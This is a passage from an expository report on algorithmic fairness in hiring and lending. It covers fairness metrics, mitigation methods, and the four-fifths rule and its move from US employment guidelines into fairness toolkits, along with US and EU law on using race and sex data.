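Their version for yes-or-no decisions applies to the hiring tool. Its mean squared error is 0.161, and men make up 70.6% of the able applicants and 61.5% of the others, so the budget is about 0.0145. Roughly four-fifths of it comes from unequal error rates and the rest from unequal predictive value. A mitigation method that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only move unfairness from one part to the other, while one that makes the tool less accurate increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin ran existing methods on the COMPAS data, improving one metric tended to worsen another and increase the total.

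*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a different way. It finds that the unavoidable violations shrink as the score becomes more accurate or the base rates move closer together. Better prediction therefore helps with fairness in this sense, contrary to the common belief that a company must trade accuracy against fairness. But the budget is a net figure, so unfairness to women in one place can cancel out unfairness to men in another. It also does not detect errors in Y.

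### Methods for reducing a disparity

Researchers group methods for reducing unfairness by when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving more weight to successful women in the records. In-processing changes how the model is trained. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model is trained to predict each person's sex from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalized whenever the second is correct. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model.

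Hardt and colleagues demonstrated the best-known post-processing method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender that used one cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black people who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than other reliable borrowers. To achieve equal opportunity, the lender sets a separate cut-off for each racial group, so that the same share of reliable borrowers qualifies in each.

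Equalised odds is harder to achieve and requires some decisions to be random. The lender sets two cut-offs for each group and uses a lottery to decide on applicants who score between them. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, came across this lottery by accident when a random setting in a widely used program produced different results in otherwise identical runs. Holding the setting constant makes the results repeatable, but the lender may still reject one applicant and accept another with the same score and the same protected characteristics.

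Most research on reducing unfairness goes into methods that need access to the training process. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, counted nearly four times as many on in-processing, which changes how a model is trained, as on post-processing, which adjusts its outputs. Yet an employer that buys packaged software can usually only adjust the outputs. The survey also found that researchers tested their methods on 2.7 datasets on average, a small basis for general claims.

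Narla's results suggest that a method's effect depends heavily on the size of the initial disparity. Narla applied one post-processing method to eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm loans. Where selection rates initially differed by more than 20 points, the method reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. Where they differed by less than five points, it increased the disparity in three of four. The five failures in the first group reversed when Narla excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on separate data, so they probably reflect poor measurement. Four cases are too few to establish that the method harms nearly fair models, but the pattern is plausible because an adjustment can easily overshoot a small gap. The hiring tool, with a gap of 15 points, falls between the two ranges.

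Chen and colleagues measured how methods for reducing unfairness changed each group's selection rate. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the advantaged group's fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. Unlike a company with a fixed number of interviews to offer, these tasks had no limit on selections, so one group's gain did not require the other's loss. The researchers then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, which preserved the other group's results and raised the overall selection rate by just 0.01 on average. This approach treats people differently by sex or race, and whether the law allows that is a separate question.

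### The abstraction traps

The most influential criticism of this way of working is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Selbst, boyd and three colleagues, two of them computer scientists. They argued that fairness belongs to a whole social setting, and that a researcher who reduces that setting to inputs and outputs removes much of what decides whether people are treated fairly. They described five such mistakes, which they called "traps".

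The framing trap is to model only the software. Equal shortlists will not produce equal hiring if the recruiters who read them pass over the women. The portability trap is to move a solution from one setting to another, as when a method that suits lending is used in a hiring tool. Benchmark datasets encourage this by rewarding methods that work on anything. The formalism trap is to suppose that a formula can capture all of fairness, including procedural complaints such as Eric Loomis's. The ripple effect trap is to forget that people react to a new tool. For example, recruiters may stop using their own judgement. The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology, when the company might do better to advertise the job more widely.

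Hardt and colleagues had already proved something close to the first of these points, using two imaginary cases. In one, a lender's score uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language people speak at home, as a shortcut. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which directly determines whether people repay and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but both produce the same statistics for group, score and outcome. No metric built from those three can distinguish the cases, because that requires knowing what the features mean.

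Defenders of formal metrics reply that a precise definition makes a dispute testable, and the COMPAS controversy supports them. Kleinberg and colleagues could identify which of their conditions each side was relying on, and anyone with the Broward County file could check both claims. When critics objected that ProPublica's threshold for "higher risk" was too low, Chouldechova recalculated the error rates at every threshold and found that the imbalance persisted. She also calculated how it could affect sentences. If a policy gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. With ProPublica's rates of 45% and 23% and a range of two years, the difference is more than five months.

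This is a good reply to the charge that metrics are empty. It is less effective against the formalism trap, because calculations cannot show which definition of fairness to use, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one. It does not address the framing trap, because a researcher can test a claim about a shortlist precisely without learning who got the job.

### Race, sex and age as data

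Before comparing groups, someone also has to decide which groups exist and who belongs to them, a decision that is not visible in the letter A in the formulas. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined how researchers do this in 60 papers on race and fairness from the first three years of FAccT, 2018 to 2020.

Of the 60 papers, 36 used racial categories in some formal way. Twelve of these left the categories abstract, so that whoever applied the method could fill them in. The other 24 used 14 different classifications, most often a division into black and white. None of the classifications exactly matched the US census categories, and only three papers explained how they handled people of mixed race. In one paper, the researchers had no data on protected characteristics, so they used the first binary feature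 in the dataset instead.

Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice of racial categories. Some reasons were practical: the data already used those categories, or the algorithm could handle only two groups. Abdu and colleagues accept that different problems may call for different categories, but they object that readers cannot judge a choice nobody has explained. The choice can also change the result, since a gap between black and white applicants may shrink or grow if black applicants are instead compared with all non-black applicants. Abdu (2023), summarising the study, adds that papers which treat race as an abstract "sensitive attribute" often stress performance and rarely mention justice.

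Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, found similar habits in a larger sample. They reviewed 139 papers published at AIES and FAccT between 2018 and 2022 that contained a formal definition of fairness. Almost 90% did not define the labels they used for protected characteristics. Researchers usually divided people into two groups, such as male and female, black and white, or young and old. When a dataset recorded a third gender category, they generally left it out of the analysis. 78% of author affiliations were with American institutions, and the reviewers see American assumptions in the categories too, such as age limits of 25 and 65. Those limits differ from the one in the main American statute on age discrimination in employment, which protects workers from the age of 40.

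*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) objects more fundamentally that such methods treat groups as interchangeable. Replacing "black" with "female" or "over 40" leaves the formulas unchanged, although the history and form of the discrimination differ. That generality lets a programmer write one tool for every case. Both reviews cover conferences where ethics and social science are prominent, so their figures may not hold for papers at general machine-learning conferences.

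### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit this method less well because their output is text. If an employer uses one to produce a shortlist, all four metrics still apply because the decision is yes or no. If the model drafts a reference or gives careers advice, there may be no single correct answer and no obvious favourable outcome. Researchers then have to create a comparison, for example by sending the model two requests that differ only in the person's name. They also have to decide which differences between the replies amount to worse treatment, a judgement already built into the columns of a benchmark dataset.

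Researchers have also become more careful about what counts as an improvement. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies of image and language tasks in which mitigation narrowed the gap by making results worse for the better-off group, or for everyone, without helping the worse-off. This would look like success on a metric that measures only the gap. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) therefore looks for methods that improve fairness without reducing performance, and extends the comparison from image classifiers to models that handle both pictures and text. A carefully tuned model with no fairness method often did as well as the specialised methods, and none of those methods was best on every dataset. Making the training data more varied improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets, although the technique was not designed to reduce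 bias.

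## How a legal test became a software metric

Few real tools select men and women at exactly the same rate, so a programmer who wants statistical parity has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. Many have taken the threshold from American employment law, where the four-fifths rule flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Government investigators used the rule to decide which employers to examine. Computer scientists turned it into a definition of disparate impact, and some software now reports whether a tool passes or fails it.

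### A rule of thumb for investigators

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official reason for choosing 80%. According to one later account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew the commission's staff could not run one, and they chose 80% as a compromise between those who favoured 70% and those who favoured 90%. The Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which some writers credit as the source of the rule, in 1971, a year before California's guidelines and seven years before the federal ones.

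The federal version appeared in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted in 1978. Under them, the agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact" (in practice, another name for disparate impact). The EEOC needed a way to set priorities because it had up to 80,000 investigations a year, according to an estimate from the time. Employers cared about the threshold because a selection procedure without adverse impact did not need a validation study, which was complicated and expensive.

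Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. In 1979 the agencies added that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

Judges have also treated the four-fifths rule with caution. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) review the case law and conclude that a ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the rule had been only a rule of thumb for the courts. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to treat it as decisive in a case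 about a drug test that nearly all police officers of every race passed. When almost everyone passes, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails several times as often as another.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declares the Guidelines unconstitutional but acknowledges that they remain in effect. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding the agency's interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. Rescission would also leave the 80% threshold in any software that uses it.

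### From the Guidelines to a formula

The rule entered computer science through Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, which they presented at the KDD data-mining conference the following year. They wrote C for the decision and X for the protected characteristic, with X = 1 for the majority group and X = 0 for everyone else. A dataset has disparate impact, on their definition, if

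P(C = YES | X = 0) / P(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

For the shortlisting tool, this is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, so the tool has disparate impact.

Feldman and colleagues needed an exact definition because they wanted to prove that a decision with disparate impact helps an observer guess which group people belong to. Suppose somebody sees only the tool's decisions and guesses that everyone on the shortlist is a man and everyone else is a woman. The guess is wrong for the 35% of women who are on the shortlist and the 50% of men who are not. The average of the two, 42.5%, is the balanced error rate, which would be 50% for blind guessing. In general, if the selection rate is a for men and b for women, the balanced error rate is 1/2 − (a − b)/2. When b is exactly four-fifths of a, this equals 1/2 − b/8. Any tool that fails the 80% test therefore lets an observer guess people's sex with a balanced error rate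 of 1/2 − b/8 or less.

Conversely, if no method can predict sex well enough from the data a company feeds into its model, no model built on that data can fail the test. Feldman and colleagues used this result to certify datasets as safe. They also developed a repair that alters the data until sex is no longer predictable, with partial repairs for users who want to keep more accuracy. The mathematics is useful and would also work with a threshold other than 80%, but the definition differs from the Guidelines in several ways.

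| | Uniform Guidelines | Feldman and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | Any yes-or-no decision |
| Characteristics covered | Race, sex and ethnic group | Any protected characteristic, split into two groups |
| Group used for comparison | The group with the highest selection rate | The majority group |
| Ratio of exactly 0.80 | Adverse impact not indicated | Disparate impact |
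| Exceptions | Several, including small numbers and unusual recruitment | None |

The tool's ratio among applicants who can do the job is exactly 0.80, and how a test treats that value can matter. The agencies' worked example from 1979 clears a group with that ratio, but the formula counts it as disparate impact. The choice of comparison group matters more. If a minority group does better than the majority, the formula gives a ratio above 1, which does not count as disparate impact, whereas an investigator following the Guidelines would ask why the majority was doing badly.

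### The ratio in fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are software packages that calculate metrics for a programmer's model and often offer mitigation methods. Watkins and Chen examined seven of them, using figures from February 2022, and found that six suggested the 80% threshold.

Some of the toolkits apply the threshold well outside its legal setting. The hiring company pymetrics, which made Audit-AI, described the threshold as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and recommended it for uses beyond hiring. Two commercial products offered it to lenders, although the federal fair-lending regulations don't mention it. Aequitas accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. It also applied the test to other metrics, such as false positive rates, but no agency ever proposed doing so. The shortlisting tool's false positive rates are 10% for women and 12.5% for men, a ratio of 0.80, so it would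 just pass on that metric.

Fairlearn, which Microsoft developed, was the exception. It used the name "selection rate ratio", suggested no threshold, and included a warning about carrying a method from one setting to another. Even so, Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, took 80% from IBM's toolkit.

Watkins and Chen call this "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. Computer scientists are trained to reduce a problem to its general form. Here they removed details that lawyers consider essential, then offered the result to companies under its legal name. In law, "disparate impact" could already mean a body of rules, the reasoning a court goes through, or the finding it reaches. The metric added another meaning, which a programmer can easily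 mistake for the finding. Watkins and Chen fear that companies will treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the more expensive work that the law requires.

The criticism of the name is convincing, but the evidence of harm is thin. Watkins and Chen say they have no data on how the toolkits affect people. They estimate that programmers had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times, but more than half of those downloads were of Fairlearn, the toolkit they praise. The other three with public figures had about 284,000 downloads together. A download also doesn't show that anyone relied on the threshold. Watkins and Chen concede that Feldman and colleagues qualified their own use of the 80% figure, and that it is hard to prove the Feldman paper led to the toolkits.

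### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A court would usually want to know whether chance could explain the gap, and a common way to find out is a two-proportion test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. If the tool treated men and women alike, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in twenty.

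| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 20 of 40 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 of 2,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.6 |

The first row is the original example, where chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The second row has the same ratio but a fifth as many applicants, so chance could easily have produced the gap. One more woman on that shortlist would raise the ratio to 0.80. In the third row, the tool comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is statistically significant because there are so many applicants. With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant, so Raghavan and Kim approve of courts that consider the size of a gap as well as its significance.

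Choosing a statistical test also takes judgement. Watkins and Chen cite a 2016 case against San Francisco in which one expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other used a chi-square test and found a significant disparity.

The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare two imaginary employers. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The other hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81. Only the first fails the rule, although the second rejects black applicants at nearly three times the rate of white applicants.

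These calculations leave out the rest of a disparate impact case, in which the parties argue about causation, justification and alternatives. Suppose the company runs a campaign to attract women, and 50 more apply, of whom the tool shortlists 10. The shortlist now has 45 women instead of 35, but their selection rate has fallen to 30% and the ratio to 0.60. The company looks worse because it recruited more widely, which is why the Guidelines make an exception for special recruiting. The ratio is also the same whether 89% of the people on the shortlist can do the job or none of them can, so it has no bearing on the company's defence. Nor does it show that another version of the tool could have shortlisted equally capable people with a smaller gap.

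### Optimising a model to pass the test

Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Kim, a law professor, worry more about when people use the test than about its name. A court applies it after a tool has been used on real applicants, while a developer can apply it beforehand by instructing a program to find the most accurate model whose selection ratio is at least four-fifths. Companies also do this by hand. They test a model, remove the data that contribute most to the disparity, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

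Raghavan and Kim argue that the test then stops being a reliable warning. In a court case, people who see a low ratio ask why women did badly. A developer who has made the ratio a target can meet it without asking why it was low. Psychologists who design employment tests have long checked the ratio in advance too, but they weigh it against other evidence about the test. An automatic search replaces that judgement with a fixed constraint, and the developer may never learn which other models were available.

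The target is also easy to reach without improving anything. A tool that selects people at random passes. A company can set its cut-off score where the selection rates match, even if men dominate the top of the ranking and recruiters start there. Or it can choose favourable test data. The shortlisting tool picks 60% of able women and 10% of other women. If the vendor tests it on 100 women, 80 of them able, it will shortlist 48 + 2 = 50. That matches the men's rate and raises the ratio from 0.70 to 1.00 without any change to the tool.

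Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model can pass the test in New York and fail it in Atlanta, or fail it in New York a few years later. Some tools have no obvious pool of applicants. When a recruiting platform searches its members' profiles and recommends ten people for a job, those ten could be compared with every member or only with members in the same industry, and a company can pick whichever comparison makes its tool look better.

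Raghavan and Kim would still compare selection rates, because biased records of who performed well don't affect the comparison and because it pressures companies to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. They would add tests that only a developer can run, because the developer's training data include outcomes. One checks whether a given score means the same thing for each group, and another checks whether the model is equally accurate for each. The law professor Henry Chambers, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, adds that employers have a practical reason to care, since a model built mainly to pass the selection-rate test may still discriminate and may also choose worse employees.

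The change in administration policy creates another risk for developers who optimise for the ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that would cover searching for a model with a ratio of at least 0.8 between racial groups, even if the finished model never uses race. Courts have not adopted this position for algorithms, but a company can no longer assume that optimising for the four-fifths rule is the legally cautious choice.

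### Other borrowed legal terms

"Disparate impact" is one of several legal terms that changed meaning when machine learning researchers adopted them. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) discuss others in US law and give two practical reasons why the differences matter. A metric will not help establish liability unless judges accept what it measures, and a company will not use a mitigation method that might itself be illegal.

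Computer scientists often describe disparate treatment as any use of a protected characteristic in a decision. In law, the central issue is whether the decision-maker intended to discriminate, and Xiang and Raji doubt that the concept makes sense for an algorithm, which has no intentions. They also point out that technical papers tend to describe protected groups as minorities, while American law on race and sex protects everyone. White men have brought some of the leading cases, and the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups do not face a heavier burden of proof. A metric that can detect only harm to a minority therefore misses some of the discrimination that the law prohibits.

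The meaning of "procedural fairness" has narrowed too. In some machine-learning papers, it refers only to which information a model uses, not to the whole process around a decision.

Comparisons between legal and technical terms can quickly go out of date, as the example of affirmative action shows. Technical papers used "affirmative action" for methods that guarantee statistical parity or take group membership into account. Xiang and Raji objected that the Supreme Court had banned quotas and points in university admissions, and allowed race only as one factor in an individual assessment. In 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, so the law is now even further from the technical usage.

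Xiang and Raji make a mistake of their own when summarising disparate impact. They write that an employer can be liable if the plaintiff "cannot establish a less discriminatory alternative", when in fact the employer is liable if the plaintiff can establish one. This is probably a drafting error, but a programmer who used the sentence as a specification would build the test backwards.

### Conditional demographic disparity in the EU

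European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that the EU's tests for discrimination depend too much on context and judicial interpretation for a program to apply them. The law sets no general figure for how large a disadvantage must be, and courts decide case by case who should be compared with whom.

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows the difficulty. British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and in 1985 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The EU Court of Justice thought that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference. But it said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the national court. A programmer would have to invent several numbers to turn that judgment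 into a threshold.

Wachter and her co-authors still thought that courts would benefit from a standard set of statistics. The Court of Justice had said in *Seymour-Smith* that the best approach was to look at both the people who met a condition and those who did not. They based a measure on this approach and called it conditional demographic disparity. For women, it compares two shares among people who have the same relevant characteristics, R:

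A_R = shortlisted women with R / all shortlisted people with R

D_R = rejected women with R / all rejected people with R

There is a disparity if D_R is greater than A_R, that is, if women make up a larger share of the rejected group than of the successful group. Without conditioning on any other factor, women are 35 of the 135 people on the tool's shortlist (26%) and 65 of the 165 it rejected (39%), a disparity of 13 percentage points.

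Now suppose the job is available at two sites and R is the site a person applied to.

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's share of shortlist | Women's share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large site | 96 of 160 | 30 of 50 | 24% | 24% |
| Small site | 4 of 40 | 5 of 50 | 56% | 56% |
| Both sites | 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 26% | 39% |

The tool shortlists men and women at the same rate within each site, 60% at one and 10% at the other. Women do worse overall only because half of them applied to the site with few places, compared with a fifth of the men.

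This is more informative than a single ratio, but somebody has to choose R. Comparing people within each site is reasonable if applicants chose their site freely, but if the company steered women towards the small site, the comparison would hide the discrimination. Comparing only people with the same length of unbroken employment could conceal a disadvantage to women who had taken career breaks. Choosing R therefore requires a legal argument about which differences between people are legitimate, and the formula can't settle it. Wachter and her co-authors accepted this and offered the measure as evidence for a court to interpret, without a pass mark.

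Amazon nevertheless built it into SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking models for bias. Clarify reduces the results to one number by averaging the subgroups, with each weighted by its size:

CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here n is the total number of people and nᵢ is the number in subgroup i. The average is convenient, but a disadvantage to women at one site can cancel out an advantage at another, so a user who looks only at the total will miss both.

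Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) took the comparison with EU law further in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. They wrote in the subtitle that the law "is not a decision tree", meaning a model that reaches an answer through a fixed series of questions. They compared well-known examples of algorithmic unfairness with European cases, and fairness metrics with the reasoning of the Court of Justice. They found that both communities often leave their moral assumptions unstated. A programmer who picks a metric takes a position on which inequalities matter, as does a judge who picks a comparison group. This qualifies Wachter and her colleagues' proposal more than it contradicts it, since neither team expects a statistic to decide a case. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Wachter's team offering courts a common starting point and Weerts and Xenidis's team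 warning that any starting point already favours some answers.

### Technical terms in legal writing

Lawyers can also misuse technical concepts, but the evidence consists of scattered examples and nothing comparable to the survey of toolkits, so it is impossible to say which community makes such mistakes more often.

The clearest example is a 2019 proposal by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development to protect housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they did not use protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. The department wanted to implement a Supreme Court ruling that plaintiffs must show a causal connection between a policy and a disparity. Xiang and Raji object that an algorithm's inputs do not establish whether such a connection exists, a point familiar from Pedreschi and colleagues' work on redlining.

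A subtler confusion is between statistical significance and causation. Raghavan and Kim themselves write that courts use significance tests to decide whether a disparity arose by chance or was "more likely caused by the challenged employment practice". A z of 2.5 makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between men and women on the shortlist, but the gap could still come from differences in the applicants' qualifications rather than from the tool.

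Almost any employment practice will produce some difference in selection rates between groups. In the Guidelines, the agencies reserved "adverse impact" for a substantial difference, and they wrote the four-fifths rule to help investigators identify substantial differences. The Office of Legal Counsel uses the term more loosely when it criticises the Guidelines. It asserts that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, and concludes that the Guidelines bring race into nearly all employment decisions.

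## Collecting and using data on race, sex and disability

Every selection rate in the hiring example depends on a column that records each applicant's sex. Many employers and lenders have no such column for race or disability, and the law sometimes forbids them to create one. Computer scientists need this information to compare groups and narrow gaps between them. Lawyers are cautious because a company that knows an applicant's race can use it to discriminate, and because European data protection law treats race and health as too sensitive for most companies to record freely.

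In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Xiang describes a stalemate in which the public wants companies to deal with biased algorithms, but many companies avoid even measuring bias for fear of increasing their legal liability. She cites a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, in which 70% of the practitioners asked said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be at least "very" useful.

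### A separate passing score for women

Suppose the shortlisting tool scores applicants out of 100 and shortlists anyone with 60 or more. The company lowers the passing score to 55 for women and leaves it at 60 for men. Twelve more women reach the shortlist, and eight of them can do the job.

| | Men, passing score 60 | Women, passing score 60 | Women, passing score 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortlist | 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
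| Able and on the shortlist | 90 of 120 | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Able women now pass about as often as able men, which is what equal opportunity requires. A computer scientist could also defend the lower passing score for women as a correction. Suppose 20 men scored between 55 and 59, and eight of them could do the job. A woman with a score in that range then has a 67% chance of being able to do the job, while a man has only a 40% chance. The tool underestimates women, perhaps because it was trained on ratings by supervisors who underrated them, and the lower passing score offsets the error.

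Even though the company meant well, this looks like disparate treatment to an American lawyer, because a woman who scored 57 gets an interview and a man with the same score doesn't. Accurate statistics about the two groups may not justify the difference either. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, although women live longer on average, because Title VII protects individuals.

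Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in response to "race norming", in which public employment offices ranked applicants only against others of the same race. A court would have to decide whether the shortlisting tool counts as an employment-related test, but the company would take a considerable risk by using separate cut-offs. If it has only 135 interviews to offer, the 12 additional women will displace 12 other people, and any man among them could sue.

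### Why removing the characteristic does not remove the disparity

Few computer scientists think that deleting sex from the data, which they call "fairness through unawareness", avoids this problem. A postcode can stand in for race, as in redlining, and Xiang stresses that many weak clues can do the same when a program combines them. Amazon abandoned a résumé filter after finding that it penalised graduates of women's colleges. The filter favoured members of a chess club but penalised members of a women's chess club.

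Deleting a characteristic such as sex from the data can make a model less accurate. Suppose equal numbers of male and female applicants have a gap in their employment history, and 30% of these men but 60% of these women can do the job, because most of the women were on parental leave. A model can learn both rates if the data include each applicant's sex, but otherwise it can learn only the 45% average, which is too low for the women and too high for the men.

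Methods that use a substitute for the characteristic also have problems. Xiang points out that if a company corrects for race using postcodes, the correction may help members of a minority who live in mostly minority areas and harm those who live elsewhere.

The 2019 proposal from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development would nevertheless have made omitting protected characteristics a legal defence. A landlord or lender accused of disparate impact could have defeated the claim at the outset by listing its model's main inputs, showing that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic, and showing that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. Xiang notes that the prediction requirement meant little, because the proposal set no minimum accuracy. The defence might have covered a model that inferred race from dozens of weak clues, but it would not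 have covered one that used race to correct an error.

The department dropped the defence from its final rule in September 2020, saying it was premature to address algorithms directly. Xiang summarised her article in *Crucial Yet Overlooked*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, where she then worked. The summary attributes the change to public comments, including Partnership on AI's own.

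### The American dispute over using protected characteristics

A company can use a protected characteristic to set separate passing scores for different groups, to measure a disparity, to choose between two finished models, or to train a model that never receives the characteristic when scoring applicants. Legal scholars disagree about how many of these uses need a special justification.

Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), classified race-aware mitigation methods as a form of affirmative action, which the law permits only under strict conditions. He argued that employers' voluntary use of these methods should nonetheless survive a challenge under Title VII, including its ban on adjusting test scores, and that some use by public bodies could be constitutional. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions has since weakened the constitutional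 part of his argument.

Pauline Kim, who wrote with Raghavan about the four-fifths rule, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers should instead start this analysis by asking whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone. Building a model involves many choices, and no applicant is entitled to the version that a company would have built if it had ignored race. If the company tests two equally accurate models and picks the one with the smaller disparity, every applicant still faces the same rule. On this view, much race-aware design is lawful without having to be justified as affirmative action. The argument is persuasive for measurement and model selection, but it offers little help to a company that sets separate passing scores for men and women, because they then face different rules.

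In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman reaches a similar conclusion by considering accuracy. She thinks designers wrongly assume that the law forbids every use of race, and that this stops them from making their models as fair and accurate as they could. A model might use race to set the weight of another fact, much as the model in the example needs an applicant's sex to interpret a career gap. The Wisconsin Supreme Court has accepted a related argument. Eric Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and the court replied that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. But Loomis argued only that this violated due process, not that it was unequal treatment, so the ruling does not settle whether the practice is discriminatory, and *Manhart* suggests that it is.

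Scholars disagree about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about the discarded firefighters' exam, for the same reason. Some think it forbids a company from repairing a model after finding a disparity. Xiang, drawing on earlier work by Kim, disagrees. She argues that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, whereas job applicants seldom prepare for an algorithm in a comparable way, and that companies revise their software all the time. She is still very unsure how the Court would treat such a repair.

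### Xiang's causal proposal

Xiang tries to reconcile the two sides through causation. American statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected characteristic, so she would have courts ask what effect the characteristic had on the decision. Whether it appears somewhere in the data would matter less. Her example is a company that wants an algorithm to help choose whom to promote, but finds that its managers used to promote women less often than men with similar reviews, qualifications and experience. The company could proceed as follows:

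1. Build a model of how managers decided on men's promotions.
2. Apply that model to the women's records, to estimate which women the managers would have promoted if they had treated them like men.
3. Replace the women's actual results with these estimates.
4. Train the new promotion model on the corrected records.

The company uses data on sex to correct the records, but the finished model can apply one rule to everybody. This is easier to defend than a separate passing score for each sex, because the company can explain which past wrong it is correcting and by how much.

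The repair depends on which question the company asks. It could ask whether the managers would have promoted a woman if they had believed she was a man, keeping the rest of her record the same. Or it could ask whether they would have promoted her if she had been born male, but that would also change her education and career, and nobody can estimate that reliably. Researchers have tested the first kind of question in hiring by sending employers matched résumés under different names. But a method that corrects only the managers' decisions leaves the reviews unchanged. If supervisors underrated women, the company will still promote too few of them when it applies the men's rule.

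Xiang thinks having to state such assumptions is an advantage because a court can then examine them. Judges already hear statistical evidence about causation, and she suspects that her proposal is more radical for machine learning, which has mostly pursued accurate prediction, than for law. But no court has tested the proposal, and the court whose decision she relies on for the importance of causation also urged judges to prefer race-neutral remedies.

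### Data protection and the AI Act in Europe

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits collecting, storing or otherwise processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Disability usually counts as health data. Sex and age are not on the list, so the company in the hiring example could compare men with women on an ordinary legal basis but would find it much harder to compare ethnic groups.

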